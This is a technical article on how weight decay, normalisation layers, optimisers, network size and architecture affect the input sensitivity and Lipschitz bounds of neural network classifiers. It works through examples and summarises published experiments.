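A network with a small enough sum of squared weights therefore cannot be very sensitive. The penalty provides an upper bound on sensitivity, but the actual sensitivity can lie anywhere below that bound and can rise while the bound falls.

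A network with two scalar layers shows this. Let $f(x)=b\max(0,ax)$ with positive $a$ and $b$, so that the slope for positive $x$ is $ab$. If $a^2+b^2=4$, the slope is at most $(a^2+b^2)/2=2$. The network reaches this bound when $a=b=1.414$. With $a=1.9$ and $b=0.62$, the penalty is the same but the slope is only 1.19. If training then moves the weights to $a=b=1.3$, the sum of squares falls by about 15%, from 4 to 3.38, while the slope rises by about 42%, to 1.69.

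This particular slack disappears once training has fully minimised the objective. For a given slope $s$, the smallest value of $a^2+b^2$ is $2s$, at $a=b=\sqrt s$, so at a minimum of the objective the penalty is $2\lambda s$, which is proportional to the slope. Under gradient flow with a penalty of $\lambda(a^2+b^2)$, the imbalance $a^2-b^2$ shrinks only gradually, in proportion to $e^{-4\lambda t}$, whatever the loss. With $\lambda=0.001$ it takes 250 units of time to fall by a factor of $e$, and without a penalty it never changes.

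### How loose the ceiling is in large networks

The product of spectral norms equals the Lipschitz constant only if each layer maps the direction it stretches most onto the direction the next layer stretches most, and no ReLU removes part of the signal along the way. Small misalignments compound in a deep network. If each of 50 layers stretches the relevant directions 6.3 times less than its spectral norm allows, the product overstates the sensitivity by a factor of about $10^{40}$.

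A gap of that size occurs in practice. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, compared an upper and a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant of ResNet50, a 50-layer image classifier, on the photograph dataset ImageNet. The upper bound was the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants. The lower bound was the largest spectral norm of the logit Jacobian at any of 200,000 training images. The bounds differed by about 40 orders of magnitude, and the upper bound was already around $10^{27}$ before training.

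The true constant lies between the two bounds, and the evidence suggests it is close to the lower one, at least for inputs that resemble the data. For a small classifier with two inputs, Khromov and Singh sampled a million points across the whole input square. The largest Jacobian norm they found was 144, compared with a lower bound of 136 and an upper bound of 389. For ResNet18, a smaller relative of ResNet50, they took the 1,000 images with the largest Jacobian norms and computed the norm at a million blends of them. The norms rose by less than a factor of two. The network might be steeper at inputs far from any photograph, but those matter less to a classifier of photographs.

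The upper bound is also a poor guide to changes in sensitivity. In one of Khromov and Singh's networks, which had a single hidden layer of 65,536 neurons and was trained without explicit regularisation, the upper bound grew 10-fold during training while the lower bound grew 40-fold. When they added the lower bound to the loss as a penalty in another experiment, the test loss improved but the upper bound hardly changed.

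Theoretical guarantees on test error have the same weakness when they rely on norm products. Yi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds*, describe a standard bound on the gap between training and test error that grows with

$$\frac{1}{\gamma^2}\ \prod_{\ell}\|W_\ell\|_2^2\ \sum_{\ell}\frac{\|W_\ell\|_F^2}{\|W_\ell\|_2^2},$$

where $\gamma$ is a required logit margin. They note that weight decay can reduce the norm terms. The formula combines weight norms and margins, as the weight-space margin theorems do, but since the product enters squared, any overstatement of the sensitivity enters squared too.

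### What the penalty measures in function space

Some slack remains even when the weights are as small as they can be for the function that the network computes. For networks with one input, one hidden ReLU layer of unlimited width and one output, Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019), in *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?*, worked out exactly how much weight each function requires. They counted half the sum of squared weights and left the biases free. The least cost of a function $f$ is

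$$R(f)=\max\left(\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}|f''(x)|\,dx,\ \ \big|f'(-\infty)+f'(+\infty)\big|\right).$$

For a piecewise linear function, the integral is the sum of the absolute changes in slope at its bends. The other term is the absolute value of the sum of its slopes at the far left and far right.

Both terms can be derived by considering one neuron at a time. A neuron $v\max(0,wx+b)$ is flat on one side of its threshold and has slope $vw$ on the other, so its slope changes by $|v||w|$ at the threshold. Its penalty, $(v^2+w^2)/2$, is at least $|v||w|$, with equality when the two weights have the same magnitude. The penalty on the whole network is therefore at least the total change in slope. Each neuron is also active at exactly one end of the line, where it contributes $vw$ to the slope. The two end slopes therefore add up to the sum of all the $vw$, whose absolute value is also at most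 the total penalty. Savarese and colleagues proved that the larger of these two lower bounds is always achievable.

The function $f(x)=2x$ has no bends, but its end slopes add up to 4, so it costs 4. One way to build it is $2\max(0,x)-2\max(0,-x)$. Now take a function whose slope is 1, then −1, then 1 again. Its two bends have size 2 each and its end slopes add up to 2, so it also costs 4. An example is

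$$2\max(0,x-1)-\max(0,x+1)-\max(0,-x-1).$$

The penalty is the same for both functions, but the straight line is twice as steep as any part of the zigzag. Other functions with the same cost spread further apart:

| Slopes from left to right | Total change in slope | Sum of end slopes | Cost | Steepest slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 throughout | 0 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 1, −1, 1 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
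| 0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 0.5 |

The function in the top row, a single ReLU, reaches the general ceiling of $(S/L)^{L/2}$, which for a two-layer network equals the cost. With more, smaller bends, the steepest slope can be made as close to zero as one likes at the same cost. This is because the penalty adds up the bends over the whole line, whereas the Lipschitz constant depends only on the steepest piece.

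With one input, though, the penalty does rule out unnecessary steepness. In the previous section's example, the function with a narrow zigzag around one training point has a penalty of 600, while $2x$, which passes through the same training points, has a penalty of 4. Savarese and colleagues showed that if a network has to pass through given values at the training inputs, joining neighbouring points with straight lines achieves the minimum penalty. Any other function through two neighbouring points has to be at least as steep as the line joining them somewhere between them. Other functions can also achieve the minimum. Networks with 20 and with 100 hidden neurons, trained on the same ten points, reached the same minimum penalty with visibly different curves.

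That result holds only for functions of one input. *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets* (Ongie, Willett and colleagues, 2019) derives the corresponding cost for several inputs. It is computed by integrating a generalised second derivative of the function over every hyperplane and adding up the absolute values. The cost is still a total over all bends, but in several dimensions the steepness also depends on the directions of the bends. The functions $\sum_{j=1}^{100}\max(0,x_j)$ and $100\max(0,x_1)$ both have a cost of 100. Where all the neurons are active, the gradient of the second has length 100, while the gradient of the first has length only 10 because its neurons point in perpendicular directions.

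Networks C and D from the previous section fit their data equally well, but the steeper one has smaller weights. The one-input guarantee therefore cannot extend to several inputs.

### The strength of the penalty

A strong enough penalty would force any network to be insensitive, because the upper bound on sensitivity falls to zero as the weights do. It would also leave the network unable to classify. How much the penalty restricts sensitivity in practice depends on $\lambda$, which practitioners usually choose for accuracy.

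The one-weight classifier from the previous section shows how little accuracy can say about this choice. Its cross-entropy favours a larger weight $w$, and a penalty of $\lambda w^2$ stops the growth where

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{w}}=2\lambda w .$$

| $\lambda$ | Slope of the logit at the minimum |
|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 6.6 |
| 0.001 | 4.7 |
| 0.01 | 2.8 |
| 0.1 | 1.2 |

A thousandfold increase in $\lambda$ reduces the slope by a factor of less than six, because the gradient of the cross-entropy grows roughly exponentially as the logit shrinks. All four settings in the table give perfect accuracy and the same decision boundary, so accuracy can't be used to choose between them. In realistic problems accuracy varies with $\lambda$, but the most accurate setting need not have low sensitivity.

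The way an optimiser applies the penalty matters too. Weight decay multiplies every weight by a number slightly below one at each update:

$$\theta \leftarrow (1-\eta\beta)\,\theta-\eta\,\nabla\mathcal L(\theta),$$

where $\theta$ holds the weights, $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\beta$ is the decay strength and $\mathcal L$ is here the loss without the penalty. Under plain gradient descent this is the same as an L2 penalty with $\lambda=\beta/2$. Under Adam, an optimiser that divides each gradient entry by a running estimate of its typical size, the two differ. Adam divides the penalty's gradient as well, so weights with large gradients shrink less, whereas weight decay shrinks all weights by the same factor. In image classification experiments, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization*, found that weight decay gave higher test accuracy than the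 L2 penalty wherever the two differed.

### Normalisation layers remove the ceiling

Most modern image classifiers contain normalisation layers. Batch normalisation, a common type, takes the input to each neuron, subtracts its mean over a batch of examples and divides by its standard deviation. Halving all the weights that feed the neuron also halves the mean and standard deviation, so the normalised value stays the same. The function the network computes therefore does not depend on the scale of those weights.

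When normalisation follows a layer, the penalty on that layer's weights can become arbitrarily small without changing the logits, the Jacobian or the Lipschitz constant. The product of weight norms is also no longer an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant, because it leaves out the division by the standard deviation, which amplifies the signal more as the weights shrink. Weight scale affects the function only in layers without normalisation after them, typically the last one.

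Yet weight decay improves the accuracy of such networks. With batch normalisation and data augmentation, it raised the test accuracy of Zhang and colleagues' ResNet32 on the 100-class image dataset CIFAR-100 from 73.6% to 77.7%. They trace the gain to the learning rate. Let $r$ be the length of a layer's weight vector. Since the loss does not change along the direction of the vector, the gradient is perpendicular to it, and the gradient's size is proportional to $1/r$. A step of that size turns a vector of length $r$ by an angle proportional to

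$$\eta\cdot\frac1r\cdot\frac1r=\frac{\eta}{r^2}.$$

This quantity is the effective learning rate. Halving the weights does not change the function, but it makes the next update rotate the weight vector four times as far.

Every perpendicular step also lengthens the weight vector slightly, so without decay the weights grow and the effective learning rate falls. In one of Zhang and colleagues' networks, the effective learning rate fell by a factor of 10 over the first 50 epochs without decay, but stayed roughly constant between scheduled reductions with decay. Higher effective learning rates make training updates noisier, and researchers have linked this noise to better generalisation.

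Two experiments by Zhang and colleagues support this explanation. In the first, they applied decay only to the last layer, the only layer where it could restrict the function directly, and accuracy did not noticeably change. Decay on the normalised layers produced most of the gain. In the second, they trained a network without decay but rescaled its weights after each epoch to match the norms of a network trained with decay. This rescaling does not change the function, but it almost closed the accuracy gap.

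These experiments measured accuracy, and sensitivity might behave differently. Khromov and Singh measured sensitivity in ResNet20, which also uses batch normalisation, on CIFAR-10. The largest Jacobian norm over the sampled images fell as they increased the weight decay, apart from a little noise. So weight decay can lower sensitivity even when most of the weights it shrinks do not affect the function's scale. The reduction must come from the layers without normalisation, from the way decay changes training, or from both.

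### Cases where decay acts on a Jacobian

Zhang and colleagues also compared Jacobians directly, in networks without batch normalisation. The table gives the squared Frobenius norm of the logit Jacobian at the end of training with stochastic gradient descent (SGD, which computes each gradient from a small random batch) and with the K-FAC optimiser.

| Optimiser and network | Without decay | With decay | Reduction in the norm itself |
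|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, VGG16 | 564 | 142 | 2.0 times |
| SGD, ResNet32 | 2,765 | 1,074 | 1.6 times |
| K-FAC, VGG16 | 498 | 51 | 3.1 times |
| K-FAC, ResNet32 | 2,115 | 64 | 5.7 times |

Weight decay lowered average sensitivity in all four cases, which is good evidence that the penalty has an effect under ordinary SGD. But some of the reduction may come from smaller logits, and shrinking all the logits by the same factor does not widen any certified radius.

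The larger reduction under K-FAC has a mathematical explanation. K-FAC multiplies each gradient by the inverse of a curvature matrix $C$. With weight decay, its update is

$$\theta\leftarrow(1-\eta\beta)\theta-\eta C^{-1}\nabla\mathcal L=\theta-\eta C^{-1}\big(\nabla\mathcal L+\beta C\theta\big).$$

If $C$ changes slowly, the term $\beta C\theta$ is the gradient of the penalty $\tfrac{\beta}{2}\theta^\top C\theta$, so decay penalises this quadratic form instead of the plain sum of squared weights.

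Now let $C$ be the Gauss–Newton matrix $G=\mathbb E[J_\theta^\top J_\theta]$, where $J_\theta$ contains the derivatives of the logits with respect to the weights. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying all weights by $\alpha$ multiplies the logits by $\alpha^L$. Differentiating at $\alpha=1$ gives $J_\theta\theta=Lz$. If the network is also linear, so that $z=Jx$ with a constant input Jacobian $J$, and the inputs have zero mean and uncorrelated coordinates with variance 1, then

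$$\theta^\top G\,\theta=\mathbb E\,\|J_\theta\theta\|^2=L^2\,\mathbb E\,\|z\|^2=L^2\,\|J\|_F^2 .$$

Under these conditions, weight decay penalises the input Jacobian. K-FAC approximates $G$, which changes the factor $L^2$ to $L$ but preserves the conclusion. The equality fails for nonlinear classifiers, but Zhang and colleagues found that K-FAC's version of $\theta^\top G\theta$ correlates strongly with the squared Jacobian norm in trained networks. Standard optimisers such as SGD lack this connection, and few practitioners use K-FAC.

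### Effects through the course of training

Networks trained with SGD can reach the same value of the penalised objective and still generalise differently. *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?* (D'Angelo, Andriushchenko et al., 2023) compares ResNet18 runs on CIFAR-10 that used the same decay strength but different initial learning rates. After the learning rate had dropped to a common final value, the runs had the same cross-entropy and weight norm, and therefore the same objective, but those with large initial learning rates had the lowest test error.

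Their explanation is that without decay, the noise in the gradients dies away as the weights grow and the training loss approaches zero. Decay keeps the loss, and therefore the noise, above zero. D'Angelo and colleagues conjecture that the average path of noisy training then leads to a stationary point of

$$\mathcal L(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2+\eta\,\sigma^2\,\|J_\theta\|_F^2,$$

where $\sigma$ is the scale of the noise, and $\eta$ and $\lambda$ together determine its size. In their experiments on Tiny ImageNet, a 200-class image dataset, larger values of the product $\eta\lambda$ led to smaller $\|J_\theta\|_F$, and the test error was lowest around $\eta\lambda=0.005$. The conjecture rests on several approximations, which they checked by experiment but did not prove.

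The Jacobian in this formula describes sensitivity to the weights, not to the input, but the first layer connects the two. Let $g$ be the gradient of one logit with respect to the first layer's values before the ReLU. The gradient with respect to the first weight matrix is $g\,x^\top$, which has norm $\|g\|\|x\|$. The gradient with respect to the input is $W_1^\top g$. Hence

$$\|\nabla_x z\|_2\ \le\ \frac{\|W_1\|_2}{\|x\|_2}\ \|\nabla_{W_1}z\|_F .$$

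If training reduces the weight gradient at the training inputs and the first layer's norm stays bounded, it also lowers an upper bound on input sensitivity at those inputs. This bound is local and involves only one layer's norm, so it avoids the looseness that compounds when the norms of all layers are multiplied. It is still only an upper bound, and it does not constrain sensitivity at inputs far from the training data.

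Recent work on curvature is consistent with this. The sharpness of the loss is its largest second derivative in any direction in weight space. Under full-batch gradient descent, sharpness typically rises to about $2/\eta$, where the updates begin to overshoot, and then stays near that value. Saether, Kolic and colleagues found in *Does Weight Decay Enhance Training Stability?* (2026) that weight decay slows this rise. In a fully connected network trained with $\eta=0.02$ and a decay strength of 0.02, sharpness settled near 80, below the 99.98 predicted by subtracting the decay strength from $2/\eta$. In convolutional networks, sharpness still reached about $2/\eta$ but oscillated less.

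Saether and colleagues also found that the largest eigenvalue of $J_\theta J_\theta^\top$, computed over many inputs at once, fell as weight decay increased in the fully connected network. By the inequality above, this could also lower input sensitivity, but they did not measure it. Their analysis covers small networks, 5,000 training images and full-batch updates, and the example with a sharpness of 80 used squared error instead of cross-entropy.

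### Weight decay added to adversarial training

The best evidence that weight decay can improve robustness comes from adversarial training, which already aims for robustness. This method alters each training image within a small range to raise the loss as much as possible, then updates the weights on the altered image. It often leads to robust overfitting, in which accuracy on altered held-out images declines late in training while the training loss keeps falling.

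Ghiasi, Shafahi and Ardekani, in *Improving Robustness with Adaptive Weight Decay*, varied the decay strength in this setting. Weak decay led to robust overfitting, and strong decay kept the networks from fitting the training data. They describe the cross-entropy and the weight penalty as conflicting objectives and propose adjusting the decay strength at every step $t$:

$$\beta_t=\beta_{\text{ad}}\ \frac{\|\nabla\mathcal L(\theta_t)\|}{\|\theta_t\|}.$$

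This keeps the ratio of the shrinkage step to the cross-entropy step constant at $\beta_{\text{ad}}$. Averaging over recent steps smooths the value, and the extra computation is negligible.

They compared the method with fixed decay on six image datasets, using a search to choose the best strength for each method. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, when each pixel could change by up to 8 of 255 brightness levels.

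| Dataset | Robust accuracy, fixed decay | Robust accuracy, adaptive decay | Weight norm, fixed | Weight norm, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 45.2% | 50.0% | 35.6 | 7.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.5% | 27.2% | 51.3 | 13.4 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 16.7% | 19.7% | 25.6 | 15.0 |
| SVHN | 44.2% | 47.1% | 102.1 | 5.4 |
| FashionMNIST | 78.7% | 79.2% | 14.4 | 9.1 |
| Flowers | 32.4% | 39.2% | 19.9 | 13.9 |

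Adaptive decay increased robust accuracy on every dataset, and increased accuracy on unaltered images on all but Flowers. A better fixed decay strength can achieve part of the gain in robust accuracy. On CIFAR-100 with the ASAM optimiser, raising the fixed strength from 0.0005 to 0.0028 increased robust accuracy from 22.6% to 26.4%, and adaptive decay reached 29.5%.

The improvement is substantial, but every network in the comparison was trained on worst-case inputs, so the loss already penalised harmful output changes. Weight decay helped the effect of that training generalise to new images. The results therefore do not show that weight decay would make an ordinarily trained network robust.

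They also do not show that the smaller weights caused the improvement. The CIFAR and Tiny ImageNet experiments used a WideResNet, which contains batch normalisation, so most of the reduction in weight norm has no direct effect on the function the network computes, and a higher effective learning rate may explain part of the gain. On four of the six datasets, the adaptively trained network also had a lower value of the fixed-decay objective than the network trained to minimise it. Fixed-decay training had evidently not reached the minimum of its objective on those datasets, so a guarantee about that minimum would not have applied to the networks it produced.

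## How sensitive ordinarily trained networks turn out to be

Networks trained with no attempt at robustness are often much less sensitive near their data than elsewhere, even though neither cross-entropy nor the weight penalty forces sensitivity down. Novak and colleagues provide the most evidence, having trained more than 335,000 fully connected networks for one experiment alone. The settings they list include no weight penalty, so their results concern cross-entropy, architecture, data and optimiser rather than the full standard objective.

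### Lower sensitivity near the data

In a separate experiment, Novak and colleagues trained a 20-layer ReLU network on MNIST 128 times and measured its average sensitivity along three closed loops through the input space. The first was a random ellipse, whose points have about the same length as real images but don't resemble them. The second passed through three training images of different digits, and the third through three images of the same digit. The Frobenius norm of the probability Jacobian stayed roughly constant along the ellipse. On the second loop, it dropped sharply near each training image and rose again between them. It rose less between the images on the third loop, where the blends look more like real digits.

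Softmax saturation at confidently classified images could alone produce this pattern. But Novak and colleagues also counted how often ReLUs switched on or off along each loop, which doesn't depend on the softmax. This count also fell near the training images, so training had changed more than the network's confidence. Fewer switches mean that the logits have fewer bends, but their slopes can still be steep. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the output probabilities have low sensitivity near the data, but it doesn't show whether the logits do.

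### Networks with the same training accuracy

To find out what else affects sensitivity, Novak and colleagues compared pairs of CIFAR-10 networks that shared every setting but one. Both networks in a pair usually had to classify all 50,000 training images correctly. Three of the comparisons bear on training:

- Random labels gave a higher average Jacobian norm at test inputs than correct labels.
- Full-batch training gave a higher norm than training on small random batches. The full-batch runs used L-BFGS, an optimiser that estimates the curvature of the loss, so batch size was not the only difference.
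- Data augmentation, which here meant shifting images by up to four pixels and flipping them at random, gave a lower norm. Few augmented networks reached 100% accuracy on the original images, so this comparison was exempt from the accuracy requirement.

In all three, the network with the lower norm also had the smaller gap between training and test accuracy. The same relation held across a much more varied set of 2,160 CIFAR-10 networks, all with 100% training accuracy, and on three other image datasets. When training accuracy is 100%, the gap equals the test error.

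So fitting every training image does not determine how sensitive a network is. Training loss is also a poor guide to generalisation. Of the 2,160 networks, the one with the best test accuracy had a training loss many orders of magnitude higher than some of the less accurate ones.

Part of the correlation with test error follows from the choice of output. Let $J_y$ be the row of the probability Jacobian for the correct class, $p_y$ that class's probability, $n$ the number of classes and $M$ the mean squared length of one logit's derivative. If that length varies little between logits and inputs, Novak and colleagues' approximation gives

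$$\|J_y\|_2 \approx c\,\sqrt{M}\;p_y(1-p_y), \qquad \sqrt{\tfrac{n}{n-1}}\ \le\ c\ \le\ \sqrt2 .$$

With ten classes, $c$ lies between 1.05 and 1.41. As with two classes, the norm is largest at $p_y=0.5$ and vanishes as $p_y$ approaches 0 or 1. A high average over test inputs can therefore come from steep logits or from uncertain predictions on many images. Uncertain predictions are also more likely to be wrong, so some correlation would remain even if every network had equally steep logits. This would help explain why the logit Jacobian predicted test performance less well in their experiments.

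### Test loss and the scale of the logits

Forouzesh and colleagues measured the logits and found an even stronger relation, but with test loss instead of test accuracy. They trained convolutional networks from several families on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images until the training loss was close to zero. The correlation between the logarithms of the test loss and the output-noise variance $S$ was 0.97. In their comparison of four convolutional architectures, whose Jacobian results were given earlier, the correlation between test loss and $S$ was 0.648 when $S$ was measured before the softmax and 0.381 when it was measured after.

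The fall from 0.97 to 0.648 has several possible causes. The first comparison uses logarithms and a wider variety of networks, some of which started from much larger weights than others. A trend over a wide range can give a high correlation even if it predicts poorly within any narrow part of that range, and the fit was worse among the least sensitive networks. The further drop to 0.381 is easier to explain, because saturation hides the sensitivity of confidently misclassified images, which have the highest losses.

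Logit scale probably contributes to the 0.97 correlation. Multiplying all logits by $c$ multiplies $S$ by $c^2$. If the network is already confident, it also multiplies the test loss by roughly $c$, because the loss on a misclassified image is then close to the gap between the winning logit and the correct one. Networks that differed only in logit scale would therefore lie close to a straight line of slope 1/2 on a log-log plot of test loss against $S$, with a correlation near 1, even though they would predict the same classes and have the same certified radii. The approximate theory of Forouzesh and colleagues predicts the same slope, so a good fit to that theory does not rule out this explanation.

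The effect of logit scale was tested on small MNIST networks by dividing each network's logits by a constant that brings its confidence closer to its accuracy.

| Correlation with $S$ | Before rescaling | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Test loss | 0.958 | 0.841 |
| Classification error | −0.757 | 0.087 |

Before rescaling, the networks with higher logit sensitivity made fewer errors. After rescaling, sensitivity was almost unrelated to error, but lower sensitivity was still closely associated with lower test loss.

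Forouzesh and colleagues also trained networks with and without regularisation, by which they mean dropout (switching off random neurons during training), batch normalisation and max-pooling (keeping only the largest value in each small patch). All three lowered both $S$ and the test loss, and batch normalisation had an especially large effect. None of them penalises the weights, so these runs are not evidence about the L2 penalty.

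The starting weights may have made the effect of batch normalisation look larger than usual. In these runs every initial weight came from a Gaussian with variance 1, which is very large for a wide network. A layer with $H$ inputs then multiplies the expected squared signal by $H$, and the ReLU halves it. For an untrained network with $d$ inputs, $M$ hidden layers (a different $M$ from above) and $m$ logits, Forouzesh and colleagues derive

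$$S=\frac{d}{m}\left(\frac{H}{2}\right)^{M}\sigma^2 .$$

With 500 neurons per layer, $S$ grows by a factor of 250 at each layer. Batch normalisation cancels this growth wherever it is applied, so some of the improvement probably comes from undoing an unusual initialisation.

The effect of the initial scale persisted through training. The formula gives nearly the same value for a 4-layer network with 500 neurons per layer and a 5-layer network with 165, since $250^4$ and $82.5^5$ are both close to 3.9 billion. After training, the two networks had the same $S$ and test loss.

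### Minima of the penalised objective

The studies so far provide little evidence about cross-entropy combined with an L2 penalty. Wang and colleagues examined that combination on the Iris data, using a network with three hidden layers of 25 neurons and an L2 strength of 0.001. They searched for minima with methods that chemists use to find the stable arrangements of molecules, rather than relying on ordinary training runs. They descended from many random starting points to local minima, looked for saddle points between them, then descended on both sides of each saddle to find more minima. They found 763 minima with different values of the objective.

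For each minimum, Wang and colleagues measured the box volume of the logits when every flower measurement could vary by up to a fixed fraction of its range in the dataset. They used Reluplex, a solver that decides exactly whether any allowed input pushes a logit outside a proposed interval, and narrowed each interval with repeated queries. At a fraction of 10%, minima with lower objective values tended to have smaller average box volumes.

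This is some evidence that networks tend to have low sensitivity when training minimises the standard objective well. It does not conflict with the poor results for training loss among Novak and colleagues' networks, because those networks had no penalty to stop them from lowering their loss by scaling up the logits.

A tendency for minima with a lower objective to be less sensitive does not guarantee that a single run will find a less sensitive network. Wang and colleagues report no correlation coefficient between the objective and sensitivity, but if it were 0.7 and the two were jointly Gaussian, the minimum with the lower objective would be the more sensitive in about one in four randomly chosen pairs.

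The relation can't hold without exception either. Setting all weights and biases to zero gives a local minimum of this objective. Near that point, the part of the logits that depends on the input is a product of four small weight matrices, so it shrinks with the fourth power of the weights, while the penalty shrinks only with the square. Any small move that makes the logits depend on the input therefore raises the penalty by more than it lowers the cross-entropy. Changing the constant part of the logits doesn't help, because the three species are equally common in the data. This minimum has a cross-entropy of $\log 3 \approx 1.10$, far higher than a useful classifier's, and a box volume of zero.

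A training run also ends at one point, which may not be a minimum. The search was designed to find many different minima, not to find each one as often as stochastic gradient descent would, so even a perfect ranking of the 763 minima would not show which of them training usually reaches.

### Network size

Sensitivity also depends on how easily the network can fit its data. Khromov and Singh trained five-layer convolutional networks of increasing width on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, without explicit regularisation. The table gives the largest spectral norm of the logit Jacobian over the training images in one set of runs. The parameter counts follow from the architecture.

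| Width | Parameters | Largest Jacobian norm |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9,985 | 148 |
| 7 | 19,271 | 634 |
| 10 | 38,870 | 756 |
| 20 | 153,340 | 172 |
| 30 | 343,410 | 124 |
| 40 | 609,080 | 106 |

The peak lies close to the point between widths 11 and 12 where the number of parameters equals the number of training images. Networks of about this size can only just fit the data. Test loss often peaks there too and then falls as networks grow, a pattern known as double descent. In a similar experiment with CIFAR-100 images, averaged over four runs per width, sensitivity and test loss rose and fell together. Khromov and Singh also found such peaks in fully connected networks and with squared-error loss. Gamba and colleagues (2023) independently linked sensitivity to double descent, using an estimate of the Lipschitz constant.

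Novak and colleagues offer a possible but untested explanation. A large network can fit the same data in many ways, some with low sensitivity, whereas a small one may need extreme weights to fit the data at all. A network that is too small doesn't fit every image, which may be why networks of width 5 have a low norm.

Khromov and Singh connect the peak in sensitivity to the peak in test loss through the disagreement between networks trained from different random seeds. Let $f_\zeta(x)$ be the output of the network trained with seed $\zeta$, $\bar C$ the Lipschitz constant of the average network and $C_\zeta$ that of an individual one. Comparing each output with the output at the zero input gives

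$$\mathbb E_x\,\mathrm{Var}_\zeta\big(f_\zeta(x)\big)\ \le\ 3\big(\bar C^2+\mathbb E_\zeta\, C_\zeta^2\big)\,\mathbb E_x\|x\|^2+3\,\mathrm{Var}_\zeta\big(f_\zeta(0)\big).$$

The outputs of networks with low Lipschitz constants therefore cannot differ much, as long as they match at the zero input. With squared-error loss, this variation between networks is one component of the expected test error, and in the experiment it accounted for most of the peak. The bound was loose but followed a similar trend.

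Network size also changes how random labels affect sensitivity. Khromov and Singh replaced a growing share of CIFAR-10 labels with random ones. Sensitivity rose as long as the network could memorise the labels, then fell once it could not. Larger networks fitted random labels with less sensitivity than smaller ones. Novak and colleagues saw the rise but not the fall because they compared only networks that had memorised every label.

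Modern image classifiers usually have far more parameters than training images, which puts them on the favourable side of the peak. However, the sevenfold fall between widths 10 and 40 is in logit norms, and the margins may have shrunk too, so it does not imply a sevenfold gain in robustness.

### Transformers

Transformers, which use attention layers to combine information from different parts of an input, may tend more strongly towards low sensitivity. Vasudeva and colleagues report that transformers learn less sensitive functions than other architectures do. They measured how much the output changes when random noise alters individual tokens, the pieces of text or image that a transformer receives. Altering a whole token can be a large change, so a low score does not imply a small Jacobian, let alone a small worst-case change in output.

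The finding also cannot extend to all inputs because, as Khromov and Singh note, a standard attention layer has no finite Lipschitz constant if its inputs are unrestricted. Any claim that transformers have low sensitivity must therefore specify a range of inputs, usually those near the data. Even if transformers tend towards low sensitivity within that range, size still affects it. Image transformers trained on CIFAR-10 showed the same kind of peak in sensitivity with size as other networks.

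### Loss, architecture, data and optimiser

Several experiments changed one aspect of training at a time. In the table, "peak logit norm" is the largest spectral norm of the logit Jacobian over the training inputs. The rows from Khromov and Singh come from small fully connected networks trained on MNIST1D, a ten-class dataset of short signals. The multiples in those rows are calculated from the trends that Khromov and Singh fitted.

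| Change | Measure | Effect | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error instead of cross-entropy | Peak logit norm | Slightly lower | Khromov and Singh |
| Adam instead of SGD | Peak logit norm | Much higher | Khromov and Singh |
| Five hidden layers instead of two | Peak logit norm | About 6 times higher | Khromov and Singh |
| 4,000 training examples instead of 100 | Peak logit norm | About 4 times higher | Khromov and Singh |
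| Convolutional instead of fully connected, 450,000 parameters each | Output-noise variance of the logits | Much lower | Forouzesh and colleagues |
| ReLU instead of a saturating activation | Average probability Jacobian norm | Lower | Novak and colleagues |

The choice of loss had a small effect on the sensitivity of the logits. Squared error ties the outputs at the training points to fixed targets of 0 and 1, whereas cross-entropy lets the logits grow. Applying the softmax to the cross-entropy network greatly reduced its sensitivity, so the choice between logits and softmax outputs mattered more here than the choice of loss.

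Khromov and Singh trained networks with Adam and SGD until the gradient of the loss was equally small, which took about 1,100 epochs with Adam and 83,000 with SGD. The Adam networks were still more sensitive, so faster training does not fully explain the difference. Their weights had also moved further from their initial values, which Khromov and Singh suggest is the cause. Two networks can therefore minimise the same loss on the same data and differ widely in sensitivity because of the optimiser alone.

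How depth affects sensitivity depends on what else stays fixed. Khromov and Singh kept the width at 64 and found that extra layers lowered sensitivity before training but raised it after training. Forouzesh and colleagues recommend deeper networks, but they compare deep, narrow networks with shallow, wide ones.

Sensitivity is a limited predictor of generalisation because it also depends on training set size. More data normally improves test accuracy, but here it raised sensitivity, presumably because the network's output had to vary more to fit more points. Low sensitivity can therefore indicate good generalisation among networks trained on the same data, but a network trained on very few examples may have low sensitivity only because it had little to fit.

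## Why sensitivity rises and falls from epoch to epoch

Most of the measurements so far come from networks at the end of training, but the Iris runs of Wang and colleagues, described at the start, follow sensitivity from epoch to epoch. Sensitivity shows no clear trend in these runs. They may not be typical, because Wang and colleagues present them as samples with an "undesired evolution" of sensitivity. The paper does not report the number of runs, the optimiser, the batch size, the learning rate, or whether the curves come from the exact solver or the less compute-intensive estimate of box volume. It also offers no explanation for the irregularity and goes on to introduce a loss that penalises sensitivity.

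Several mechanisms could produce such curves. Most of them already appear in a single training update.

### What one update does to sensitivity

Let $\mathcal S(\theta)$ be any measure of sensitivity that changes smoothly with the weights $\theta$, and let $\mathcal L$ be the cross-entropy averaged over the training set. Write the L2 penalty as $\tfrac{\beta}{2}\|\theta\|^2$, so that $\beta$ is twice the $\lambda$ of the standard objective. The small batches of SGD add a random error $\xi$ with mean zero to the gradient. With learning rate $\eta$, one update changes the weights by

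$$\Delta\theta=-\eta\,(\nabla\mathcal L+\beta\theta+\xi),$$

and for small steps it changes sensitivity by about

$$\Delta\mathcal S\ \approx\ -\eta\,\langle\nabla\mathcal S,\nabla\mathcal L\rangle\ -\ \eta\beta\,\langle\nabla\mathcal S,\theta\rangle\ -\ \eta\,\langle\nabla\mathcal S,\xi\rangle .$$

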